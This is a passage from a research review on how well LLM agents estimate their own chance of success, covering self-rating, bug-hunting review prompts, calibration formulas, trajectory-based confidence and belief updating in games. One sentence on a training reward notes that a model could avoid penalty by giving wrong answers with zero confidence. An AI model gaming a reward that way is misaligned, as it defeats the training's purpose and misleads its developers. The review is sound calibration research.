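For all three models, the agent that had seen no solution was slightly better at ranking the attempts by how likely they were to succeed than the agent that had reviewed the solution. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change draws attention away from the difficulty of the problem. One task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the attempt, the agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of an option that it had no way to look up. After seeing a tidy change that used one possible name, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

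The data provide only weak support for this appealing explanation. None of the differences is statistically significant, and if seeing the solution made no difference, the results for all three models would still point in the same direction one time in four. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded only 22 times and GPT-5.2-Codex only 35. The study does establish that reviewing the finished code gave no large advantage, which is surprising because the review had strictly more information to use.

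### Falling confidence that predicted nothing

During the attempts, the second agent's average confidence fell for every model. It fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's attempts and in 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so a drop was little sign that an attempt was in trouble. The two averages stayed within five points of each other throughout. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell slightly more in successful attempts, by 46 points against 38, so a rule that stopped attempts after a large drop would have tended to stop those that were going to succeed.

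Gemini 3 Pro is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.62 to 0.52 and GPT-5.2-Codex's stayed near 0.53. The samples are small, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Claude Opus 4.5's results also show that an average forecast can become more accurate without the individual forecasts becoming more useful. Its mean estimate of the chance of success began at 64% and was 37% halfway through, much closer to the actual rate of 27%, but its estimates at that point barely distinguished successes from failures. The mean then rose from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% in the ordinary review, although both covered the same hundred attempts.

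### What happens when the reviewer looks for bugs

The bug-finding prompt, which Kaddour and colleagues call adversarial, tells the agent to find and report problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before estimating the chance of success. One failed change was meant to make a library catalog return an additional book identifier. The ordinary reviewer, which was asked whether the change was correct, saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier before anyone saw it, and gave the change a 25% chance.

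On average the prompt lowered estimates by 12 to 15 points and gave the best calibration of the three main methods for every model. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The reviews took almost twice as many steps and cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

When most attempts fail, however, any method that lowers the reviewer's estimates of success will improve calibration, even if it doesn't help the reviewer find bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the prompt lowered the estimates for successful attempts and for failed ones.

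| Model | Drop for successes | Drop for failures | AUROC, ordinary review to bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 to 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt simply took about the same amount off everything. A cheaper way to do that is Platt scaling, which passes each estimate c through a curve,

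1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

where α and β are chosen to fit past outcomes. With a positive α, this leaves the ranking unchanged. Applied to the ordinary reviews, it brought ECE down to 0.01, far below the 0.30 from looking for bugs. Such a low figure probably means that the rescaled estimates all sat close to 35%, which would be little help in deciding which changes to trust.

For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates fell more where the code was wrong, as they should if the reviewer is finding real bugs. Recalibration cannot produce this difference. But the results could be luck (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), and it would take a larger set of tasks to find out. A company with a good record of past outcomes can combine the two methods by rescaling a bug-hunting reviewer's estimates. Without such a record, a company can only use the prompt, and its estimates will probably remain too high.

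A second opinion from another model is of limited help because the models often make the same mistakes. Before the attempts, all three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the problems, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. In the bug-finding reviews, they agreed on 44% of the problems and were right in 38% of those cases. The high estimates were not just due to models favoring their own work. In a small test with 25 problems, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own changes 74% and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

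### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while the agents that watched Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence almost every time. The studies differed in several ways, so these results do not contradict each other.

The most obvious difference is that Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which could see its own plans and earlier estimates, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an outsider. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* also found that stated confidence exceeded success, and attributes this to the act of asking, because an agent that has committed to an action will tend to justify it.

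All three methods tested in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) relied on agents reporting on themselves. Commitment may explain why agents grow more confident as they work, but it can't fully explain overconfidence, because the outsiders in the other study had no commitment and still rated finished changes far too highly.

The outsiders also saw something different at each stage. Three-quarters of the way through, the code is often incomplete, and the prompt asked about signs of confusion. The reviewer may have partly judged the work as it stood rather than as it would be when finished. That would explain the fall during the attempt and the jump once there was a complete change to review.

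Finally, the tasks on SWE-bench Pro were harder. The agents failed about seven times in ten, and a failing agent tends to leave error messages and abandoned approaches. GPT-4o, the only model whose confidence fell substantially in the earlier study, was also the weakest model in that study. Finding out which of these differences matters would require asking the working agent and an outsider to estimate the chance of success at the same step of the same attempts, which neither study did.

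*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a newer study of embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body, fits the pattern of rising confidence more closely. Eight models judged the outcome of a task more accurately after it was over than before it began, but they also became more confident in their judgments. Late in the task, all eight were more confident than they were accurate. Because a model can be confident that a task will fail, these figures are not directly comparable with a stated chance of success.

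### Are newer models better?

The models in both studies are now old. Barkan and colleagues tested models released between spring 2024 and fall 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), came out in November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Nobody seems to have repeated either study in full on models from the second half of 2026, but there is newer work similar to parts of them.

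In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to forecast their chance of success before attempting command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a project. They compared GLM-5.2, a large model with openly available weights, with two small models, the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for this kind of work. Each model attempted each task 32 times, which gave a fairly good estimate of its real chance of success. Adding each model's reported overconfidence to its success rate gives these average forecasts on an easier benchmark, TBLite, and a harder one, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

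| Model | TBLite: forecast | TBLite: actual | Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

The models' forecasts seem to reflect roughly how hard a task is, but not how good the model is. When the tasks got harder, every model lowered its forecasts by nearly as much as its success rate fell. But on TBLite, the models' success rates were as much as 31 points apart, while their forecasts differed by only 9. Tmax-9B succeeded more often than the model it was built from but forecast slightly less success. On one task involving authentication over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

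Claude Opus 5 appears to be an exception to the pattern of overconfidence. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild programs from their compiled versions and grade their own work from 0 to 100, then compared those grades with scores from hidden tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated their work by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, but Claude Opus 5 usually graded its own too low. An earlier post on the same research, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, reports average errors of 7 points too high for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 to 15 points too low for Claude Opus 5.

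It would be a mistake to read this as modesty, or even as better self-knowledge. The real scores averaged about 61 for GPT-5.5, 65 for Claude Opus 4.8, 82 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97 for Claude Opus 5. Combined with the average errors, they imply that all four models gave themselves something between 80 and 90. An agent that always says 85% is overconfident when it succeeds 60% of the time and too cautious when it succeeds 97% of the time, and at some point in between it will look perfectly calibrated. Nor did the newer models reliably notice a disaster. When asked to rebuild the programming language PHP, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both gave themselves around 70, and their real scores were 7 and 14.5. (These were preliminary experiments, and the older pair of models received a different prompt from the newer pair.)

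A strong model can also be overconfident when the problems are very hard. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62% and never fell below 50%, but it solved only nine conjectures (10%). The estimates were still of some use for deciding which conjectures to try first, with an AUROC of 0.71. Because overconfidence depends so much on task difficulty, a gap between confidence and success that shrinks from one generation of models to the next may only mean that the benchmark has become easier for them. There are probably real differences between current models too. In question answering with tools, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident and 82% correct, while Claude Fable 5 was close to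 calibrated when the evidence was easy to find.

The most encouraging recent result is that models can pick out successful attempts better than chance once the work is finished. Suvarna and colleagues had each model score, one by one, the records of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task, then checked whether the highest-scoring attempt had succeeded. On TBLite, a random pick would have succeeded 42% of the time and a perfect judge's pick 85%. GLM-5.2's picks succeeded 65% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B's picks from its own attempts 54%. Task difficulty can't explain why the models beat random choice, because they were comparing attempts at the same task, so their scores must have reflected something about the individual attempts. When GLM-5.2 judged its own attempts, it closed 74% of the gap between random and perfect choice on TBLite and 52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

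These judges had an advantage over the reviewers of SWE-bench Pro, who mainly saw a finished change and could not run it. The judges read the commands and the system's responses, including any error messages and test results, and were instructed not to believe the agent's claims of success.

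## How do tool results and earlier steps change stated confidence?

Suppose the agent cleaning up a company's login system wrote "this account is unused" in its notes at step 3, and this judgment has an 80% chance of being right. At step 30 it is about to delete the account. If the account really is unused, there is a 95% chance that all will go well. If a script is using it, the chance is 10%, because somebody may notice in time. The agent's confidence should then be

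0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%

An agent that reads its own note as a fact will say 95%, an error that *LProp* (2026) also warns about. Writing "80% sure" in the notes would correct the calculation, but *LProp* points out that a score alone leaves out the alternatives. If the agent had written "probably unused, otherwise the invoicing script", it could recognize an automated invoice at step 20 as evidence against "unused".

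A good tool result reduces uncertainty, although researchers often describe uncertainty as building up over a run. If the agent searches the company's code for the account's name with a tool that finds 80% of scripts, and gets no match, the chance that the account is unused rises from 80% to 95%. The forecast for the deletion rises from 78% to 91%.

### Formulas for passing uncertainty on

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, divide the uncertainty of a decision into a part that belongs to the decision itself and a part inherited from earlier ones. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits if the agent would always do the same thing and 1 bit if it is equally likely to do either of two things. For two steps, the formula is

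H(Y₂) = H(Y₂ | Y₁) + I(Y₂; Y₁)

Here Y₁ and Y₂ are the two decisions. The term H(Y₂ | Y₁) is the entropy that remains in the second decision once the first is known, and the mutual information I(Y₂; Y₁) is the entropy inherited from the first. A longer run has one inherited term for every earlier decision.

Suppose that over many runs the agent judges the same account unused 80% of the time and in use 20% of the time. It deletes the account in 95% of the runs where it judged it unused and in 5% of the runs where it judged it in use. After either judgment, the second decision looks nearly settled, with an entropy of 0.29 bits. But over all the runs the agent deletes the account 77% of the time, which is an entropy of 0.78 bits. The other 0.49 bits come from the first judgment, so examining the second step alone would miss them.

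An exact calculation would have to follow every branch a run could take, so Duan and colleagues sample ten possible decisions at each step, follow one, and repeat the whole run ten times. They estimate the inherited part from how much the sampled alternatives at earlier steps differed. On tasks in a Linux operating system, this gave an average AUROC of 0.77 over five models, against 0.75 for the best method that only averaged the uncertainty of the steps. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the score by 4 to 7 points. The gain is modest for ten complete runs, but it suggests that earlier decisions contain useful information.

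The method measures how much the agent's behavior varies between runs, not how likely the agent is to be wrong. If the agent wrongly judges the invoicing account unused in every run, it carries forward no uncertainty from that judgment, even though the invoices stop every time.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the steps of a run with a weighted root mean square:

U = √( (1/N) × Σ (W_i × U_i)² ), summed over the N steps

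U_i is the uncertainty of step i, calculated from token probabilities, and W_i is the step's weight. Suppose the first of two steps has an uncertainty of 0.6 and the second 0.1. Using only the last step gives an overall uncertainty of 0.1, while giving both steps a weight of 1 yields 0.43. If the first step has a weight of 1.5 and the second 0.5, the overall uncertainty is 0.64.

The weights depend on how far a step has moved from the original question and how poorly the tool's result fits the action. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved condition from a series of measurements, uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track. People have to label example steps by hand to train it. With GPT-4o on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the learned weights raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.81. They made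 no difference on HotpotQA, whose questions also require combining several facts.

This method averages uncertainty across steps, although Zhao and colleagues call it propagation. The first step's uncertainty has no effect on the second's, and a run of 100 steps scores the same as a run of two equally uncertain steps, even though the longer run has many more chances to go wrong.

Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, sketches a rule in which confidence does carry over from step to step:

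c_t = δ × r_t + (1 − δ) × c_(t−1) × γ

The new confidence c_t is a weighted average of the current step's raw confidence r_t and the previous confidence multiplied by γ, which is lower when the last tool result was more unexpected. In the simplest case, γ is the probability the agent had given to that kind of result. Suppose the weight on raw confidence, δ, is 0.4, the previous confidence is 0.8 and the raw confidence is 0.9. The new confidence is then 0.79 if the agent had given the result a 90% chance, and 0.41 if it had given it 10%. The rule is meant to catch cases where a confident mistake produces a misleading result that makes the agent even more confident. Mao has not yet tested it on agents, and it has the obvious flaw that any surprise lowers confidence, including good news.

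### Search results and code results

These formulas prescribe or estimate how uncertainty propagates. An agent's stated confidence is a separate matter, and it seems to depend partly on the tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three settings: without tools, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table shows average stated confidence on questions the model got wrong in all three settings, so lower is better.

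| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and a passage that shares words with the question can look like support for the answer. The agent may also become more confident just because it has searched. *SMARTCAL* (2024) reported an extreme case, in which models tended to state 80% confidence whenever they used the search tool.

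The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the subject matter as well as the tool. Confidence in mathematics started at 97%, so it had little room to rise. On AIME 2024, telling the untrained model to use code also cut its accuracy from 12% to 4%, so its confidence may have fallen because it had trouble using the tool. Confidence of 87% is still very high for answers that are all wrong. Coding agents constantly get error messages and remain overconfident.

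Clear feedback also helps only with the question it answers, and the system's response to a deletion establishes only that the account is gone.

To reduce overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues trained models with a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence q:

- right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

An earlier reward gave 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence, so a model could avoid any penalty by giving a bad answer with zero confidence. The 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.09 under that reward, but its accuracy was 22%, compared with 43% after ordinary training. The new reward gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. Accuracy under the new reward was 46%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.30. On a question set the model had not trained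 on, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19 and AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.76.

The new reward favors honesty only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. For a model with a chance p of being right, the best figure to state is

q = p × β₁ / (p × β₁ + (1 − p) × β₂)

so if β₁ were twice β₂, a model with an even chance would do best by claiming 67%. The training also helped with mathematics, but ECE on the two AIME sets stayed above 0.5, much worse than for the trained search agents. Running code may make a model less sure of its wrong answers, but it didn't make the model well calibrated on hard problems. (All the models in the study had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.)

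### Confidence at the end of a long search

The best results for stated confidence come from long web searches. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are very hard to find online. The models gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each final answer. They were almost never right when they stated less than 70. When they stated more than 95, their accuracy was more than double the average of around 30%. They were still badly overconfident, since even the better model was right only 53% of the time when it stated 90 to 94.

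Confidence scores that rank answers well are enough for deciding when to try again. Ou and colleagues chose a confidence threshold using separate questions and restarted any search that ended below it, for up to ten attempts in total. In the best version for gpt-oss-120b, each new attempt also received the rejected answers and an instruction to find a different one. Accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 34% to 55% with an average of 3.9 attempts, while a majority vote among ten attempts reached 48%. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese version of the benchmark, the vote was slightly more accurate than any restart method but took about three times as many attempts.

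*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines when stated confidence becomes informative during a search. Five models stated their confidence at every step on three sets of research questions. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones, averaged 0.85 at the end of a run but only 0.60 halfway through, and was still below 0.70 at 90% of the way. Average confidence at the halfway point was 77%, though only 31% of the runs succeeded. If every run with confidence below 90% had been stopped halfway, 64% of the stopped runs would have been failures, hardly more than the 62% of all runs that failed.

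On BrowseComp, agents explicitly switched from one line of search to another at least once in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 switches per run. Stated confidence was a poor predictor of the outcome before the last switch and a considerably better one afterward. Li and colleagues conclude that early figures refer to a path that the agent will later abandon. If so, the agents were estimating whether their current path would work, but a forecast of eventual success should also allow for the chance that this path fails and a later one works.

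Lin and colleagues object that a score from the final step comes too late. The delay matters when the agent has done something it can't undo by restarting, such as deleting forty accounts. It does little harm in a web search, because reading pages changes nothing and the agent can start again. Li and colleagues got better accuracy for the same number of steps by restarting after a finished run than by making the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence dropped.

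### Why searches look better than coding

When models reviewed finished software changes, the AUROC of their stated confidence was between 0.51 and 0.64, compared with 0.85 for finished searches. Stated confidence was better at ranking successes above failures for searches, but it was much too high in both settings.

The task is probably part of the reason. A BrowseComp question contains several clues, so an agent that has found a candidate answer can check it against each of them, and an agent that has found nothing has good reason to be unsure. The prompt in *BrowseConf* also told the models never to reply that they could not find an answer, so some of the low-confidence answers were presumably guesses that the models would otherwise have withheld. Such guesses are easy to recognize as bad. In contrast, a failed code change may look just as good as a successful one until the hidden tests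 run.

The method of asking also differed. Separate agents that could not run anything reviewed the code changes, whereas Li and colleagues had three of their models state their own confidence while working on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. AUROC at the end was 0.79 to 0.87, so computer work isn't necessarily harder to judge than research. Halfway through, it was 0.66 to 0.78, clearly better than in the searches. The researchers suggest that commands leave lasting changes that make it harder to switch approaches, and the agents did switch less often.

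All of these AUROCs pool different tasks, so they partly reflect which questions were hard. This could raise the AUROCs on the search benchmarks if their questions vary more in difficulty, but no published comparison shows whether it does.

### Calculating confidence from the record of a run

Someone with access to token probabilities doesn't need to ask the agent anything. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduce Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which reduces the token probabilities of a whole run to 48 numbers. Some describe how confidence changes from one step to the next, and others how much it fluctuates within a step. The rest cover the first and last steps in particular, and general features such as the number of steps. A logistic model turns these numbers x into a forecast:

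confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

The method learns the weights w and the constant b from past runs with known outcomes. One version sets many of the weights to zero, which helps when only a few hundred runs are available. The table compares that version with the agent's stated confidence on basic facts (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

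| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, calculated | Brier, stated | Brier, calculated | AUROC, stated | AUROC, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the calculated forecasts have far lower errors but rank the runs only slightly better, so most of the improvement must come from learning that the agent usually fails. On the other two sets, the ranking improved too, so the token probabilities contained information that the agent's stated confidence did not.

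The same distinction explains when the method transfers to new tasks. A model fitted to SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one fitted to HotpotQA itself. A model fitted to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a model fitted there, with an AUROC of 0.65. The same signs predicted failure on both tasks, but the failure rate differed, so its ECE was 0.50 instead of 0.03.

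Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general version to seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks not used in the fitting. The general version's ECE of 0.12 was better than the 0.14 from fitting to GAIA directly, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.65 against 0.69. Its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering "50%".

### How stated confidence ranks against the alternatives

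In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared several kinds of confidence estimate on the same runs. Five models attempted 478 tasks that required a series of tool calls, such as changing an airline booking. After each run, the model reviewed the record up to its last action and judged whether it had succeeded, either by stating a probability or through the probability it assigned to the token "True". Bouchard and Chauhan also calculated scores from the token probabilities of the actions, and repeated each task three times to see whether the runs agreed. They took the best-performing variant of each kind of estimate for every combination of model and benchmark, then averaged the results.

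| Estimate based on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the actions in repeated runs | 0.71 |
| The model's judgment of its own run | 0.69 |
| Agreement between the outcomes of repeated runs, as judged by another model | 0.69 |
| Token probabilities of the actions | 0.63 |
| Agreement between the final messages of repeated runs | 0.60 |

Self-assessment thus came close to the best method and needed one extra request instead of three extra runs. Choosing the best variant after the fact also tends to favor kinds of method with many variants, and self-assessment had only two. But on the airline tasks, the AUROC of its stated confidence ranged from 0.40, which is worse than guessing, to 0.70, depending on the model.

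Scores from token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on tasks about phone service, averaging one such score over the run gave an AUROC of 0.73, while the same score from the first step alone gave 0.23. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* likewise found that the rule for combining steps can matter more than the measure of uncertainty. Bouchard and Chauhan also tried weights modeled on those of Zhao and colleagues, but these did worse than using the last step alone. This was not a fair test of the original method, because Bouchard and Chauhan had no hand-labeled steps to train on.

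### What the agent knows and what others can calculate

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should model an agent's uncertainty across the whole sequence of decisions. Several of the methods above do so, but they don't show the agent the resulting estimate. Duan and colleagues infer uncertainty from repeated runs, and Zhang and colleagues infer it from token probabilities and past outcomes. Probes give outside estimates of the same kind. A company can use such an estimate to halt a run even if the agent can't report or act on any doubt of its own.

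A calculated forecast can do better than stated confidence, as it did on GPQA, even if the agent knew no more than it said, because the calculation also used the outcomes of earlier runs, which the agent never had. A fairer test would give the agent the same history of successes and failures before asking for its confidence.

An outside model can also predict only the outcome its makers fitted it to predict. Holistic Trajectory Calibration predicts whether an answer is right. To predict whether a deletion will stop the invoices, it would need a record of past deletions and the damage they did, which few companies have. The agent will answer a question about the invoices without such a record, but the success of stated confidence on web searches is no evidence that this answer would be reliable.

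## Can agents say how unsure they are about what they cannot see?

An agent's uncertainty about the hidden state of its environment can differ widely from its uncertainty about whether it will succeed. For example, an agent may have no idea which of three rooms contains a key but still be almost certain that it will find the key, if it has time to search them all.

### What a correct report would be

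Suppose the key is in the kitchen, the bedroom or the study, and the agent has no reason to favor any of them. It searches the kitchen and finds nothing. If searching the right room finds the key 80% of the time, the chance of finding nothing in the kitchen was 20% if the key is there and 100% if it is in another room. Bayes' rule multiplies each room's starting probability by the chance of this failed search if the key is in that room, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

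| Room | Before the search | Chance of finding nothing | Product | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 9% |
| Bedroom | 1/3 | 1 | 0.333 | 45.5% |
| Study | 1/3 | 1 | 0.333 | 45.5% |

An agent that now says "the key is not in the kitchen" is treating a 9% chance that it is there as zero, and an agent that still gives each room a one-in-three chance has not updated its estimates after searching.

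The kitchen and the bedroom were equally likely at first, and the failed search of the kitchen made the bedroom five times as likely as the kitchen. If a second, equally thorough search of the kitchen also failed, the odds would be multiplied by five again, to 25 to 1 for the bedroom. The same evidence should always change the odds by the same factor, however late in the run the agent finds it.

Things can also change while the agent isn't looking. If there is a 10% chance that somebody has since moved the key to one of the other two rooms, the probability that it is in the kitchen should rise from 9% after the first search to about 13%, even though the agent has seen nothing new. So an agent that searched the kitchen fifty steps ago should be less sure that the key isn't there than one that has just searched it.

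### Hidden cards, strategies and secret words

Games are a convenient way to check such reports because the researchers know all the hidden facts. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, two players choose action A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent has a fixed strategy, such as playing A 70% of the time, which the model has to infer from earlier rounds.
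- In a variant of poker, three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card wins, and nobody sees the others' cards.
- In The Chameleon, three of the four players know which of 16 words is the secret one. The fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each player gives a one-word clue. The chameleon tries to work out the word, and the others try to work out who the chameleon is.

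The researchers measured what information the models had about five things: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing), an opponent's card, the secret word and the chameleon's identity. Of these, a player could in principle calculate only the equilibrium from the rules. For each, the researchers added a question to the record of the game and took the model's answer. They also read the same information from the model's activations just before it chose its action, usually with a linear probe.

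The models' answers were less accurate than the probes in four of the five cases. On the equilibrium, they were worse than always guessing the average. The probes were trained on many games with known answers and the models were not, but this advantage doesn't explain the whole gap. When Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the visible facts of the game, it came close to the probe on the opponent's strategy but did no better than chance on the equilibrium. The model must therefore have partly worked out the equilibrium itself, even though it could not report the result.

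In the fifth case, the secret word, the models' answers were better. The researchers could not train a standard probe, so they measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word. They had not tuned this method to find the right answer, so its poor result probably reflects the method more than anything special about secret words.

These comparisons measure whether the models knew the hidden facts, which is slightly different from whether they knew how unsure to be. For the cards, the word and the chameleon, the researchers used the probabilities of the answer tokens to find the most probable answer, then scored how often it was right. For the opponent's strategy, the model wrote out probabilities, but "plays A 70% of the time" is a claim about the opponent. A model should be very unsure of that figure after two rounds and much less unsure after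 thirty, but it had no way to express the difference in its answer.

Accuracy about the hidden facts also fell when a model had to combine several inferences. In the easiest version, the prompt described two possible types of opponent by how often each plays A, and the model had to identify which it was facing. Probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When each type instead had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds, probe accuracy dropped below 65%. In the hardest version, the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out the strategies first, and some results were close to chance. The accuracy of the models' own answers declined in the same way.

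The extra details about red and blue rounds should have helped, because they give more ways to tell the types apart. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, did benefit from them, and their answers about hidden facts were considerably more accurate in almost every test. This suggests that part of the gap between the information the open-weight models held and the answers they gave arose because they had to answer immediately.

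### Weak reactions to new evidence

Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the models changed their beliefs by the right amount. In one of their prompts, the first type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the second type 63%. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should therefore grow by a factor of 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25, whether it is round 1 or round 15. The researchers correlated the logarithms of these factors with the changes in the models' beliefs.

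Early in the games, changes in the beliefs read by the probes followed Bayes' rule much more closely than changes in the models' answers did. Both then drifted away from the rule. For the probes, the correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. The changes also became too small. For example, if a change were half the correct size on the logarithmic scale, an opponent's choice of A would multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.25. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same decline in their answers, but more slowly.

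Updating beliefs too little late in a task may do little harm against an opponent who never changes, because the agent has usually learned how the opponent plays after ten or fifteen rounds. It is more dangerous when the environment can change or when the most important observation comes late. For example, an agent that has believed for forty steps that an account is unused needs to revise that belief sharply when it finds the account's name in an invoicing script.

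Some agents fail to react to such an observation. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that needs a knife, sees one on a countertop and then goes off to search for one. They collected 100 cases of this kind from the household simulation ALFWorld. Beliefs of this sort are hard to observe directly, so the researchers added a yes-or-no question to the history, such as whether the key is in the box, and measured how strongly the model favored "yes" or "no". To remove any bias from the question's wording, they subtracted the model's preference when it saw the question without a history.

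Before the action that led to the neglected observation, the agents leaned only slightly either way. After the action, but before seeing its result, they formed a strong but wrong belief about what had happened. The result moved them a little toward the truth, but on average they still leaned the wrong way. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When the researchers added a plain description of the true state to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and they succeeded much more often.

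The researchers picked cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, so the average doesn't measure how often agents cling to a belief. It does show that the agents could use the information once somebody spelled it out, so their failure was in not getting it from the observation.

The proposed remedy has the agent write down what it expected its last action to do, compare this with what happened, and then revise a written summary of its surroundings. This raised success rates by about 3 percentage points on average when Wang and colleagues only changed the prompt, and by about 10 points when they trained small models to do it. In a test with DeepSeek V3.2, the agent succeeded on 49.8% of tasks with this method and on 46.3% when prompted to reflect several times, which used more text. However, the model writes the "expectation" with the new observation already in its prompt, so it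 isn't a real forecast. The summary contains no probabilities, so even when the method corrects a false belief, it doesn't show how sure the agent is of its true ones.

### Good beliefs, poor choices

A correct belief is of limited use if the agent doesn't act on it. For the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action given the belief the probe had read from the model. In about 95% of games, this action had a higher expected payoff than the action the model chose. The models also didn't choose the best actions given the beliefs they stated in words.

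The 95% figure counts even tiny gains, so the size of the loss is more informative. The researchers compared always choosing the better action with the model's mixture of the two actions, and a model that chose the better one 99% of the time would still score slightly lower. Llama 3.1 70B gained only 34% of the difference between random and perfect play, roughly what it would get by choosing the better action two-thirds of the time. Acting on its decoded beliefs would have recovered 96% of the remaining difference.

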